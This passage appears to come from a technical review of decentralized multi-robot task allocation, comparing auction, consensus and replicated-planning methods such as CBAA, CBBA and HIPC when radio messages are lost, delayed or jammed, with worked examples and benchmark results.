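CBAA and CBBA do not require agents to agree on the data. Brunet's *Consensus-Based Auctions for Decentralized Task Assignment* (2008) describes them as reaching consensus on the assignment rather than on the fleet's situational awareness, meaning what each agent knows about the tasks, the team and the surroundings.

CBBA suits teams whose data are bound to differ. In the satellite design of Perone and Hays, each satellite keeps its own catalogue of nearby objects, and CBBA is attractive partly because it still produces an allocation when the catalogues disagree. It also reduces traffic. Each catalogue entry holds 6 numbers for an object's estimated position and velocity, and another 21 for a symmetric table of the uncertainties. Replicated planning would have to keep all 27 identical on every satellite, for every object, while a bid reduces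 them to a single score.

Bids can also keep information private. *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (Lujak, Giordani and colleagues, 2020) surveys fleets of independent drivers and couriers, who may share some information if it helps them but won't disclose everything. Replicated planning is impossible in such a fleet, however good the network, because the agents don't all have the same inputs.

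Bidding can also be quicker when agents don't wait for team-wide agreement. Johnson, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Decentralized Task Allocation Using Local Information Consistency Assumptions*, distinguish algorithms that need the whole team to agree on some facts from those in which each agent uses its best current estimate. In their simulated missions with 200 tasks, a version of CBBA that spread every agent's bundle to the whole team could take significantly more rounds than ordinary CBBA. Conflicts often arise between agents close together in the network, who can settle them without waiting for the rest.

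When the network splits, an algorithm that depends on team-wide agreement can either wait for a reconnection that may never come or carry on within each part and risk making incompatible decisions. Johnson and colleagues argue that local algorithms handle disconnection naturally, but this means only that each part can keep working. The two halves can still duplicate each other's tasks, as the split ring showed. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues list low resilience to disconnection among CBBA's weaknesses.

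Bidding reduces the quality of the assignment. In the running example, CBAA misses the optimum by one point. Also, no agent can make an assignment final for the whole team, because a better bid may still be on its way.

Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues avoid shared data in another way, by giving every task one owner. In their example, park rangers ask a passing aircraft to check a location, and that aircraft owns the request until it passes it to another. Only the owner can reassign the request, so the rest of the team does not need an up-to-date list. Neighbouring aircraft repeat short cycles in which they compare positions and requests and then exchange ownership. In tests, the version that took account of workload cut average service times by 6 to 16 per cent compared with the best existing methods. The tests measured the whole method, including how it chooses new owners, so the result isn't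 evidence for ownership alone.

### Predicting teammates, then bidding

The hybrid information and plan consensus algorithm (HIPC) combines replicated planning with bids. Each agent plans for itself and some of its teammates, using what it knows about them, and the agents then compare bids to remove conflicts. Johnson reports in *Decentralized task allocation in communication contested environments* (2016) that seeking consensus on both the information and the plan performs better than seeking it on either alone.

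The running example shows, in simplified form, where the gain comes from. Suppose A and B have each other's scores, C and D have each other's, and each pair plans greedily, taking the highest score first. A and B both predict that A will take task 1 and B will take task 3, so B bids for task 3 immediately instead of bidding for task 1 and losing. C claims task 2 and D claims task 4. The four claims are compatible in the first round of bidding, whereas CBAA needed a second.

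A wrong prediction can block progress. Suppose B's copy of A's row has an 11 for task 3, where the true score is 3. B predicts that A will take task 3, so it bids 9 for task 1 and loses to A's 10. If B kept trusting the prediction, nobody would do task 3. Johnson, Choi and How (2014) therefore have each agent track which of its predictions turn out to be wrong and remove those that stop the team from settling. B would then plan for itself alone and claim task 3 in the second round, as in CBAA. They found that even inconsistent knowledge of teammates sped up agreement when agents used it this way. The bids determine the final assignment, so a bad prediction can delay agreement but does not leave a lasting conflict.

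The table compares the methods on the running example, with every agent in range of every other. In the last column, A misses B's update and all other messages arrive.

| Method | Broadcasts needed | Total when data match | Total when A misses the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicated planning | 4 | 29 | 21 |
| Replicated planning with a second exchange | 8 | 29 | 29 |
| CBAA | 8 | 28 | 28 |
| HIPC, with greedy planning in pairs | 8 | 28 | 28 |

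HIPC removes a round of bids here but adds one for sharing scores, so it saves a round overall only if the agents were going to share that information anyway. The comparison also depends on the size of the problem. Here the agents share only four short rows of scores, and the planner solves the problem instantly. With longer routes, agents have to share the inputs they use to calculate scores, and every agent repeats the planning for the whole team.

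### Why agents cannot be certain that their data match

No number of acknowledgements can make replicated planning safe over a link that may drop messages. This follows from the two generals problem in distributed computing.

Two armies are camped on opposite sides of a city. They win if both attack, and an army that attacks alone is destroyed. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the defenders may capture any messenger. The generals want a procedure that leads to an attack, but never by one army alone.

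Suppose such a procedure exists, with a finite number of messages, and choose the version with the fewest. The general who sends the last message gets no reply to it, and so acts the same way whether or not it arrives. The procedure has to work even when that message is lost, so the other general must also act the same way without it. Leaving out the last message therefore gives a procedure that still works with fewer messages, which contradicts the choice of the version with the fewest. The only remaining possibility is a procedure with no messages, in which the generals attack without having communicated.

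For A and B, planning with B's new score corresponds to attacking in the two generals problem. B sends the update, but can't switch to the new score until it knows that A has received it. A acknowledges the update, but can't switch until it knows that B has received the acknowledgement. Every further acknowledgement has the same problem, so neither agent can ever safely switch. Santoro and Widmayer's limit leads to the same conclusion, because for two agents it is one lost message per round.

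This argument also applies when each task has an owner. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues rely on each request having exactly one owner at any time, but handing over a request requires an exchange between two agents. If the old owner gives up the request as soon as it sends the message, a loss leaves the request with no owner. If it waits for an acknowledgement, a lost acknowledgement leaves two owners, as it does in an auction. The designer can choose which failure to allow but can't prevent both.

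### Weaker assurance that is good enough

The two generals argument shows that agents can't be certain they have the same inputs, but they can make mismatches rare, detect most of them, and limit the harm from the rest. Version numbers are the simplest tool. Each agent numbers its updates and attaches to its plan the versions it used, such as A5, B8, C3, D6. If A's list has B7 and B's has B8, A knows it missed B8 and can ask B to resend it. Agents can't use version numbers to detect a corrupted copy, or a programming error that gives two different updates the same number.

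Agents can check whether they have the same inputs by comparing hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a set of data, and with a good hash function two different sets will almost never produce the same code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes however large the input is, so agents can compare a whole map by exchanging one short message. They have to put the data in the same order and number format first, or identical data will produce different hashes. The hashed data should also include the planner's version, its settings and the list of team members. A mismatch does not show which entry is wrong, so designers often need a second tool to find it. Neither tool ensures that the data is true. If a member equivocates, telling different members different things, the others need a protocol for interactive consistency, which lets the honest members agree on what each member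 reported.

A cut-off time gives updates a chance to arrive before the agents plan. For example, the agents might plan at noon using only updates stamped at least five seconds earlier. Their clocks have to agree closely, and the plan always uses information at least five seconds old.

The right margin depends heavily on how the network loses messages. Suppose each of the four agents sends its latest row directly to the other three once a second, five times before the cut-off, using twelve links in all. If each link drops a quarter of its messages independently, the chance that some agent misses every copy of another's row is about 1.2 per cent. In Lott and Honary's burst model, with the same average loss, the chance is about 81 per cent, and doubling the margin to ten sends reduces it only to about 51 per cent. Passing on other agents' rows would help a great deal, since B's row could reach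 A through C or D, but not if a jammer is blocking everything sent to A.

The designer also has to decide what agents do when the check fails, and the check depends on messages that can be lost. A may see four matching hashes while B misses one and sees only three. If agents follow the new plan when all hashes match and the old plan otherwise, A and B will follow different plans. It is safer to treat the plan as a first set of claims. Before starting a task, each agent announces it along with its own score, and the agents settle any conflict by bidding. In the stale-entry example, A and B would both announce task 1, B would give way to A's score of 10, and the team could still get 28 points.

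### When the assumption is safe

A designer can rely on identical inputs if all of the following are true.

- Every agent runs the same build of the planner with the same settings, and the planner uses no unseeded random choices and no time limit that could change its answer.
- A rule based on the data breaks every tie, and the arithmetic gives the same result on every agent's hardware.
- Each agent plans only from published data, including the data about itself.
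- The agents compare versions or hashes that cover the scores, the task list and the team's membership.
- Updates reach everyone before the cut-off in the worst bursts of loss that the designer expects, as well as at the average loss rate.
- The inputs change slowly enough that a plan based on the cut-off data is still useful when the agents carry it out.
- The network stays connected, or agents that lose touch have a fixed fallback, such as a reserved area that nobody else will enter.
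- No member lies, and outsiders cannot forge updates.
- If two agents do follow different plans, the team can afford a duplicated or uncovered task until the next planning round.

Careful programming can satisfy the first four conditions, but the other five depend on the network, the mission and the members. If the network or the pace of change is the problem, it is better to let the agents' data differ and have them agree on bids. Neither assuming the same inputs nor agreeing on bids protects the team from a lying member.

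## How much performance falls when messages are lost

Agents that bid can work from different data, but they still need to receive each other's bids. Suppose the team in the running example uses CBAA and A's bid of 10 for task 1 never reaches B. B sees no bid higher than its own 9, so A and B both do task 1. C does task 2, D does task 4, and nobody does task 3. The total is 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 instead of 28.

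In the first round, each agent broadcasts to the other three, which makes twelve copies. Only losing the copy from A to B can do this damage, because A keeps task 1 whether or not it hears B, and nobody else bids for the tasks that C and D claimed. If the agents exchange bids only once and the network drops each copy with probability 0.25, three in four missions score 28 and one in four scores 22, for an average total of 26.5.

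CBAA recovers from most single losses because agents send their whole tables in every round. In the second round, A repeats its bid, and C and D pass it on if they heard it. If the network drops a quarter of copies, the chance that B has still not heard of the bid after two rounds is about 1.2 per cent. If it drops half, the chance is about 14 per cent. A program can save traffic by sending only the entries that have changed, as Lott and Honary's version of CBAA does. A then announces its bid only once, and C and D each pass it on once if they heard it. If B receives none of these three copies, it may never hear of the bid. The chance of this is about 5 per cent when the network drops a quarter of copies and 28 per cent when it drops half.

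### Three models of a lossy link

Researchers simulate the radio links to measure the effect of lost messages over many missions. Three models are common, and each determines separately for every sender and receiver whether a copy of a message arrives.

In the Bernoulli model, the link drops each copy of a message with the same probability p, regardless of what happened to earlier copies. The chance of losing all k copies is p^k, so sending a few copies makes it very likely that the message gets through.

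Real links often fail for a while and then recover. The Gilbert–Elliott model represents this with a link that switches between a good state, which delivers messages, and a bad state, which drops them. In Lott and Honary's version, the link may change state after each message. The chance that a good link stays good is g, and the chance that a bad link stays bad is b:

g = 1 − (1 − ρ)p

b = ρ + (1 − ρ)p

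Here p is the average share of messages lost, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the link's state at one message and its state at the next. When ρ is 0, this is the Bernoulli model. Lott and Honary set ρ to 0.8. At that value, with a quarter of messages lost, a bad spell lasts 6.7 messages on average, compared with 1.3 for a run of losses in the Bernoulli model. The chance of losing k copies in a row is p · b^(k − 1), where b is the chance that a lost message is followed by another loss. Ten copies in a row are lost about 6 per cent of the time, compared with about one time in a million under Bernoulli loss.

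The third model, Rayleigh fading, makes loss depend on distance. A signal weakens as it travels, and its reflections from the surroundings can strengthen or cancel it. Lott and Honary calculate the received power P, in decibels relative to a milliwatt, as

P = 30 − (40 + 30 · log10 d) + 10 · log10 h

where 30 is the transmitted power, d is the distance in metres and h is a random multiplier drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The message arrives if P is at least S, the weakest signal the receiver can decode. The probability of delivery is therefore exp(−d³ · 10^((S + 10)/10)), and doubling the distance multiplies the exponent by eight.

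In one of their tests, S is −50.66 and the four robots stand in a line, six metres apart. The formula gives a loss of about 2 per cent of messages between neighbours, 14 per cent at twelve metres and 39 per cent at eighteen, an average of 12 per cent over all pairs. This is probably less harmful than losing 12 per cent between every pair, because robots that are far apart are less likely to choose the same target.

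### Auctions with a single auctioneer

A lost bid does less damage when one machine makes all the awards, because it can change who wins a task without causing two agents to take the same one. Suppose the base station auctions the four tasks in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and never receives A's bid for task 1. B wins task 1, A wins task 2, C wins task 3 and D wins task 4. The total is 29, one point more than when every bid arrived, but only because the missing bid happened to correct a greedy award.

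Lost awards and acknowledgements matter more. In *Auctions for multi-robot task allocation in communication limited environments*, by Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, the auctioneer visits any item whose winner does not acknowledge the award. If the award arrives but the acknowledgement is lost, both the winner and the auctioneer visit the item. When the link drops messages independently with probability p, the probability of such a double visit is p(1 − p), which is 19 per cent at a quarter loss and 25 per cent at half. At 90 per cent loss it falls to 9 per cent, but only because few awards arrive and the auctioneer visits nearly every item itself, so counting only double visits could make the system appear to improve.

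Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge compared six auctions, analytically and in experiments, over communication links that ranged from perfect to useless. These included a sequential auction, a parallel auction, a combinatorial auction in which robots can bid on sets of items, and G-Prim, a generalised form of the earlier Prim Allocation. Many of the auctions performed similarly when every message arrived, but their performance fell in different ways as the links got worse, so the best choice depended on how reliable the links were. G-Prim and its repeated version did relatively well when communication was poor. One plausible reason is that G-Prim keeps an item on offer until a robot wins it, so a robot whose bid was lost can bid again.

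The experiments included simulations and flights with real quadcopters. A method chosen on a good laboratory network may be the wrong one for the field.

### Six allocators on the same missions

The largest test of methods without an auctioneer is Lott and Honary's. Four simulated robots start along one edge of a 19-by-19 grid and have to visit ten known targets. Lott and Honary ran every method on the same 500 random layouts, so no method could do better by drawing easier ones. They tested each layout under 25 conditions, which were perfect delivery and eight levels of loss for each of the three models. The Bernoulli and Gilbert–Elliott levels ran from 5 to 70 per cent.

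The methods were CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC, DMCHBA and DGA. DGA is a decentralised genetic algorithm in which each robot keeps a pool of complete plans for the team, improves them by recombining and mutating the better ones, and tells the others when its best plan changes. DMCHBA is a form of replicated planning that uses the robots' reports of their positions and progress.

The table gives averages over the 24 lossy conditions. HIPC, PI and DGA had separate settings for longest route and total travel, so their figures for the two come from different runs. The message counts come from the runs tuned for the longest route.

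| Method | Longest route (steps) | Total travel (steps) | Messages sent per step travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGA | 24.49 | 67.22 | 3.38 |
| DMCHBA | 24.78 | 89.99 | 2.08 |
| HIPC | 25.12 | 66.95 | 2.61 |
| CBAA | 26.02 | 96.42 | 5.19 |
| ACBBA | 26.91 | 95.73 | 3.71 |
| PI | 29.05 | 105.92 | 2.48 |

The algorithms differed little in the longest route. DGA had the shortest in 18 of the 24 conditions, but its average lead over DMCHBA was 0.29 steps, or about half a second at the simulated robots' speed of 1.6 seconds per step. PI came last, only 19 per cent behind DGA. In total travel, PI was 58 per cent behind HIPC. HIPC and DGA took the first two places in every lossy condition, and HIPC's lead over DGA was also too small to matter much.

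When each message had an independent 40 per cent chance of being lost, the longest route rose from 21.93 to 24.36 steps (11 per cent) for DGA and from 22.10 to 24.90 steps (13 per cent) for DMCHBA. Total travel increased more. With perfect delivery, DGA's total was 53.75 steps and PI's was 62.54. Averaged over the lossy conditions, DGA's total was 25 per cent higher and PI's was 69 per cent higher, which moved PI from third place to last.

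In the corridor example, message loss can increase total travel without delaying the mission. With perfect communication, the robots at 0 and 20 each visit the nearer of the targets at 5 and 12, for a total of 13 steps and a longest route of 8. If the robot at 0 never hears that the other has claimed the target at 12, it carries on towards 12 after visiting 5, and has reached position 8 when the other robot arrives and the mission ends. The total rises to 16 steps, but the longest route is still 8. If robots have spare time, duplicated work mainly uses extra battery.

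The counts of repeat visits partly support this explanation. In the runs tuned to reduce total travel, DGA robots made 1.15 repeat visits per mission on average, HIPC robots 1.28 and PI robots 3.41, or about one for every three of the ten targets. In the runs tuned to shorten the longest route, though, DMCHBA had more repeat visits than HIPC (1.71 against 1.35) but its longest route was slightly shorter, so duplicated work does not explain the whole ranking.

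A method whose performance falls little when messages are lost can still perform worse than others. HIPC's longest route grew the least relative to its length with perfect delivery, but DGA's and DMCHBA's were still shorter through most of the range. A method can also look robust because it performed poorly even with perfect delivery. PI's longest route grew slowly too, but it was longer than the other five methods' in every condition.

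The drop in performance also depends partly on how far ahead the robots plan, which the designer controls. Lott and Honary (2026) found in *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* that losing 25 per cent of messages raised the total travel of robots using ACBBA by 19.7 per cent when they planned one target ahead and by 64.7 per cent when they could plan up to twelve.

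### Agreeing on a plan before anyone moves

A mission in this benchmark ends only when the robots have visited every target, so a task that no robot covers at first appears in the results only as extra time and travel. That suits a search that can wait, but not a satellite that passes over its target only once.

Lott and Honary's test with stationary robots is closer to the satellite's problem, because the team has to settle on a complete plan. The test leaves out CBAA, which lets each robot hold only one target at a time. The table compares results on 100 layouts of ten targets when every message arrives and when each allocation message has an independent 50% chance of being lost. The times are medians for running the whole team's calculations on a laptop.

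| Method | Viable / stable, all delivered | Viable / stable, half dropped | Computing time, all delivered | Computing time, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 53 ms | 51–53 ms |
| DMCHBA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 4.9 ms | 4.8–4.9 ms |
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 | 87 ms | 619 ms |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 | 166 ms | 1,758 ms |
| DGA | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 | 1,346 ms | 698 ms |

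DMCHBA scored 100 at 50 per cent message loss, but its robots send no allocation messages, so the simulated network had none of theirs to drop. Every robot started with the same list of targets and the same four starting positions, and nothing moved, so each robot solved the same problem and got the same answer. The test shows how well replicated planning works when the inputs are identical, but not what happens when those inputs go missing.

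HIPC's perfect score calls for similar caution. HIPC robots send claims but also predict what their teammates will do, and in this test they knew every teammate's exact position. Their plans probably agreed before any claim arrived, so losing half the claims changed little.

The other three methods had to reach agreement through messages. ACBBA robots often found a viable plan and then lost it when a late message reopened a task and released the tasks claimed after it. DGA failed because its robots send whole plans in fragments, and a receiver can use a plan only if every fragment arrives. When half of all messages are lost, a plan sent in four fragments arrives complete one time in sixteen. DGA also searches at random, so robots with identical inputs do not produce identical plans.

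With more targets, DGA falls behind HIPC and DMCHBA at lower loss rates. When the network dropped a quarter of the messages, DGA never produced a viable plan for 25 or 50 targets, while HIPC and DMCHBA always did.

Losing messages also raised median computing time about sevenfold for ACBBA and about tenfold for PI, because robots that could not settle on a division of tasks kept recalculating. DGA's drop from 1,346 to 698 milliseconds is not an improvement, since nearly all of its attempts failed.

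DGA thus did best on longest route in the moving missions but nearly worst in the standing test. A moving robot needs only a sensible next target and can correct conflicts later, so DGA robots can do well in those missions without ever agreeing on a full plan. The standing test is the better guide for teams that must commit to a plan before they go out of contact, and the moving missions are better for teams that can keep replanning.

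The moving missions also test DMCHBA more fairly, because in them the network did drop the position and progress reports its robots use to plan. It still came second on the longest route, but made more repeat visits than DGA or HIPC. Its robots may recover well because each new position report replaces the lost one. However, all the robots knew every target from the start, so no announcement of a new task could be lost.

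### Limits of the benchmark

All of these results come from simulations with identical, honest robots, no obstacles and a fixed list of targets. The loss models drop messages but never insert false ones, so the rankings don't show which method copes best with a dishonest robot. The simulations also don't include an adversary that chooses which messages to block.

The simulated network also never drops collision warnings, in which a robot announces the cell it is about to enter so that others can avoid it. These warnings always arrive after a short delay. The allocators cannot use them as reports of position, so they do not directly help with planning. But a real radio that dropped 70 per cent of bids would also drop warnings, and robots would then have to slow down or risk colliding. The measured drop in performance under heavy loss is therefore likely to be too small.

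Lott and Honary count messages rather than bytes, so a long message counts the same as a short one. The benchmark also leaves the robots' calculation time out of mission time, which favours DGA. With perfect delivery, DGA's robots used 9.6 seconds of processor time per ten-target mission, compared with 0.025 seconds for DMCHBA.

In their follow-up, *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, Lott and Honary (2026) ran CBAA, ACBBA, PI and HIPC on processors that real robots carry. Instead of assuming that calculation takes no time, they made each simulated robot wait while its calculation finished. New targets appeared during the missions. The network delivered every message and the robots did not physically move, so the study did not test message loss on hardware, but it showed that a team can stall even when no messages are lost. All 3,000 missions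 finished when calculation took no time. When it took as long as on the larger of the two processors, 60 missions did not finish, and 59 of those used ACBBA.

### Why other comparisons rank the methods differently

*Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication* (Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues, 2020) used the same three loss models and the same kind of mission as Lott and Honary's benchmark, but ACBBA, which came fifth of six in that benchmark, did better here. The paper compared CBAA, ACBBA, HIPC, PI and DHBA, the single-task method from which DMCHBA descends, on 50 random missions per condition. When communication was good, the longest route assigned to any agent was generally shortest under ACBBA. When communication was poor, ACBBA remained among the best, though HIPC and PI sometimes sent fewer messages.

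Lott and Honary attribute the difference to their wider range of methods and different way of running missions. The wider range explains only part of it. The earlier comparison did not include DGA or DMCHBA, but it did include HIPC and CBAA, which both finished ahead of ACBBA in the newer one.

The timing of messages is a more likely explanation for the difference between the two studies. Nayak and colleagues ran each allocator every 0.1 seconds, and their procedures send the current bids on every pass. If the network drops half of all messages independently, the chance of losing all ten copies sent in one second is about 0.1 per cent, so an agent rarely goes long without current bids. Lott and Honary's robots run the allocator only when they need a target, and their ACBBA sends only what has changed. With perfect delivery, each robot in a team of four called ACBBA an average of 27 times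 during a ten-target mission. Each of Nayak and colleagues' agents ran its allocator 27 times in under three seconds.

Two models called Gilbert–Elliott can also produce very different bursts of message loss. In Nayak and colleagues' model, the link changes state at most once a second, while Lott and Honary's links can change state after every message. With Nayak and colleagues' highest setting for a bad link, an outage lasts ten seconds on average, long enough for an agent to cross more than half the map.

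The two teams also score bids differently. Nayak and colleagues' allocators count the distance an agent has already travelled, which favours giving new targets to agents that have travelled less and so shortens the longest route. Lott and Honary's bids count only the distance still to go. This may explain why Nayak and colleagues, tuning ACBBA with perfect communication, chose a limit of 25 tasks per bundle, while Lott and Honary chose 2 for the same goal. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

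The best algorithm also depends on the mission. When the agents in Nayak and colleagues' study had to find the targets before visiting them, CBAA was generally the better choice under poor communication, though HIPC sometimes gave shorter routes by using more messages. Planning many tasks ahead helps less when an agent has to start its plan over after each discovery.

*Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested CBAA, CBBA, HIPC, PI, DHBA and DGA with lost packets, delays and bit errors. When the team planned in advance, CBBA was the most reliable method and needed the least communication. CBBA agents send their full lists in each round, so the next list replaces one that went missing. ACBBA saves traffic by not repeating old information, which may explain why it produced only 9 stable plans out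 of 100 in Lott and Honary's test. Lott and Honary cite a simulation study, *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, 2019), among their sources for duplicated and unassigned tasks with ACBBA when packets go missing.

When the team planned during the mission, Cao and colleagues found that CBBA gave the best routes, but DHBA was more reliable and communicated less in harsh conditions. DHBA agents share their costs and each solve the whole assignment, so this result gives some support for replicated planning when the network drops some of those shared costs.

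Cao and colleagues also found that bit errors, which change part of a message that still arrives, caused conflicting allocations. In the running example, A's bid of 10 is 1010 in binary, and if the first bit flips, B receives 0010, which is 2. B keeps task 1 and the total is 22 again, but this time B has a wrong number in its table instead of a gap. A checksum, a short code calculated from the message and sent with it, lets the receiver detect most such errors and discard the message. The message is then treated as lost, and sending it again can correct the problem.

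## Adjusting an allocator for lost or jammed messages

A designer can often recover some of the performance lost to dropped messages without replacing the allocation method. The easiest adjustments are to send messages more than once, plan fewer tasks ahead, and send only what has changed. If almost no messages get through, the team needs a method designed for very little communication. These adjustments all work best when losses are accidental, so jamming needs separate treatment.

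### Repeating bids and awards

If a link drops each message independently with a 50 per cent chance, an agent must send a message seven times to bring the chance of losing every copy below 1 per cent. That chance is 1.6 per cent with six sends and 0.8 per cent with seven. Four sends are enough at 25 per cent loss, and thirteen are needed at 70 per cent.

These figures are for one link. Four agents that broadcast to each other use twelve links, and the chance that at least one link drops all seven copies is about 9 per cent. Reducing that chance below 1 per cent takes eleven copies, or fewer if agents also relay the messages they receive.

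Repeating a message is safe only if receiving it twice does no harm. In CBAA, a second copy changes nothing. If agents can release tasks, each copy has to carry the time of the original message, as bids in ACBBA do. Otherwise, agents could mistake a late copy of an old claim for a new one.

An auctioneer can repeat its awards without extra messages by listing all past awards in each new announcement. If the base station in the running example auctions tasks 1 to 4 in order, it sends the award of task 1 four times but the award of task 4 only once. At 50 per cent loss, the winner of task 1 misses every copy 6 per cent of the time, while the winner of task 4 misses its award half the time, so the station has to keep repeating the list after the last auction.

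Repeating awards alone can make duplicated tasks more common. In the auctions of Otte, Kuhlman and Sofge, the winner and the auctioneer both visit the item 25 per cent of the time with one award, one acknowledgement and 50 per cent loss. If the auctioneer sends the award up to k times and the winner acknowledges each copy it receives, the chance of a double visit is 0.75^k − 0.5^k, which is 31 per cent for two sends and still 13 per cent for seven. The award gets through more often, but the reply is still likely to fail. If the winner instead sends seven acknowledgements as soon as it has the award, the chance falls to about 0.8 per cent.

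This arithmetic doesn't hold when losses come in bursts. In the burst model that Lott and Honary use, a link with 50 per cent average loss that has just dropped a message drops the next one with probability 0.9. Seven sends in a row then all fail about 27 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.9^6), and it takes 39 sends to bring that below 1 per cent.

Spreading the copies out works better than adding more, if the link recovers with time. Suppose its state can change every tenth of a second, with the same correlation from one tenth to the next. Seven copies sent a tenth of a second apart all fail 27 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent if they are sent a second apart. With the wider spacing, however, the bid may arrive six seconds late.

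The calculation fails under jamming, because every copy sent while the jammer transmits is lost. Repeating a bid helps only if the jammer stops before the bid is out of date, or if another agent can relay it around the jammer.

### Shortening the bundle

Lost messages do more damage when agents plan many tasks ahead. If an agent misses a rival's winning bid for the first task in its bundle, it wrongly keeps that task and all the later bids that depend on it. If it had planned only one task ahead, it would have only one wrong entry.

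In their bundle-length study, Lott and Honary ran ACBBA, PI and HIPC on 300 layouts of ten targets, using six bundle lengths from 1 to 12. They tested the methods first with perfect delivery, then with an independent 25 per cent chance of losing each copy of a message. With perfect delivery, all three methods had the lowest total travel at length 12, which means no limit when there are ten targets. The table shows how the results changed with message loss.

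| Method | Best length for total travel, all delivered | Best length, a quarter dropped | Extra travel from keeping 12 | Increase in longest route from keeping 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | 12 | 2 | 14.4% | 30.0% |
| PI | 12 | 2 | 7.2% | 41.8% |
| HIPC | 12 | 12 | none | none |

The shift to short bundles is unlikely to be due to the particular layouts. Lott and Honary repeatedly chose the best bundle lengths on 270 layouts and tested them on the other 30. They chose 12 without message loss and 2 with it in 498 of 500 rounds for ACBBA and in every round for PI. Smaller trials with five and twenty targets showed the same shift. HIPC probably avoids it because its robots make predictions about their teammates and so depend less on each bid.

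With perfect delivery, ACBBA robots that planned only one target ahead (a bundle length of 1) travelled 23 per cent further than those with no limit. But if the goal is to minimise the longest route, the bundle length does not need adjusting for message loss in the ten-target missions, because a length of 1 was best with and without it.

The study tested only one loss rate, with no bursts, so it does not show at what rate the shorter bundle starts to perform better. A designer has to retune the bundle length under the expected loss, because a length chosen on a perfect laboratory network is a poor guide, at least for ACBBA and PI.

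### Sending only when something changes

Repeating messages can fail if the extra traffic causes more loss. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) addresses the congestion and message loss that occur when all neighbours broadcast at once. A designer can check whether congestion is causing a team's losses by measuring loss with one agent transmitting and then with all of them. If loss rises sharply, sending fewer messages may help more than repeating them.

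In their version of CBBA, an agent broadcasts its lists only if a bid or a winner in them has changed since the previous round. In the running example, all four agents broadcast in round 1, when they make their claims, and in round 2, because each has learned the others' bids. In round 3, A, C and D broadcast because they have just learned that B claimed task 3, and in round 4 nobody does. That makes 11 broadcasts, compared with 16 if every agent broadcast in all four rounds that the worst-case bound allows.

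Sao and colleagues simulated teams of 5 to 50 agents. Broadcasts fell by up to 52 per cent with one task per agent, 48 per cent with two, 45 per cent with three and 40 per cent with four to eight. The agents travelled the same average distance as under ordinary CBBA.

The proof that the result stays the same relies on a fixed, connected network in which the agents work in step and every broadcast arrives. Each agent forwards each change once, so a change moves one hop per round. Sao and colleagues leave message loss to future work.

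When messages are lost, the event rule has the same weakness as a CBAA program that sends only changed entries. If B never receives A's bid, no later round corrects the error. B also has no reason to suspect a problem, because silence is normal under the event rule, whereas in ordinary CBBA a silent round means a message was lost.

The usual remedy is a timer that forces a broadcast when nothing has changed for a while. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Aznar, Pujol and Díez, 2026) uses such a timer. A robot also starts an exchange of bids when it has built a new bundle, when its bid for its main task has changed by more than a threshold, or when it could beat a known winner by a clear margin.

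The test was a simulated rescue mission with 20 robots and 100 victims at a time. Each victim had one of three colours, and only a robot of the same colour could rescue it. With no message loss, the event-triggered robots rescued an average of 636 victims per mission and sent 557 messages. Robots of a similar design that exchanged bids at least 100 seconds apart rescued 656 and sent 1,623 messages, but the difference in rescues was not statistically significant. When the network dropped 30 per cent of messages, the event-triggered robots rescued 646 victims. At 10 per cent loss, they still outperformed ordinary CBBA.

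This is a weak test of whether event triggers survive message loss. Robots that never communicated rescued 434 victims per mission, and ordinary CBBA, with 5,428 messages, rescued 435. If bids add so little in this mission, losing some of them can't reduce rescues much. The bidding robots also knew each victim's colour when they bid, while the silent robots had to go and inspect it. The comparison does not include event-triggered robots with their radios switched off, so we can't tell how many of the 636 rescues depended on messages. Aznar and colleagues list the method's sensitivity to heavy loss as a limitation, since each of its few messages matters more.

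Their timer would also make a jammed robot broadcast less often. The interval between forced broadcasts grows, up to a limit, when a robot loses few tasks to rivals, and a robot that receives no bids loses none. A fixed interval is safer. It should be short enough that the team can tolerate an error lasting several intervals, because at 50 per cent loss a correction takes two intervals to arrive on average, and much longer in a bad burst of losses.

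### Planning for almost no messages

*Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) considers networks that deliver far fewer than one message in a hundred, because of jamming or because the agents keep quiet to stay hidden. Repeating messages is not enough in such networks. If one message in 10,000 gets through and ACBBA agents attempt 66 a second, the chance that at least one arrives in 30 seconds is about 18 per cent.

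Their two methods are a form of replicated planning in which each agent knows its part in advance, as in a sports team's playbook. The methods use only the list of targets, the number of agents and each agent's own number, not the agents' positions, which the agents could not share.

- The spatial method sorts the targets by their angle around the centre of the map, cuts the map into slices with nearly equal numbers of targets, and gives slice i to agent i.
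- The travelling-salesman method finds one short route through all the targets, using an algorithm whose answer is at most 1.5 times the shortest possible. It then cuts the route into pieces of nearly equal length and gives piece i to agent i.

After finishing its own share, an agent visits the next agent's share, then the one after that, until it has visited every share. If a message listing completed targets gets through, the receiver skips those targets.

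In the running example, the simplest playbook gives task 1 to A, 2 to B, 3 to C and 4 to D, for a total of 25 points. CBAA scores 28 with perfect delivery, and the agents score 22 if none hears the others and each takes its best task. If the agents may then check each other's tasks and no message arrives, they make 16 visits to do four tasks. But if B has been destroyed, A reaches task 2 right after task 1. The method accepts duplicated tasks to avoid uncovered ones, and it assumes that every agent has enough fuel to do the entire mission alone.

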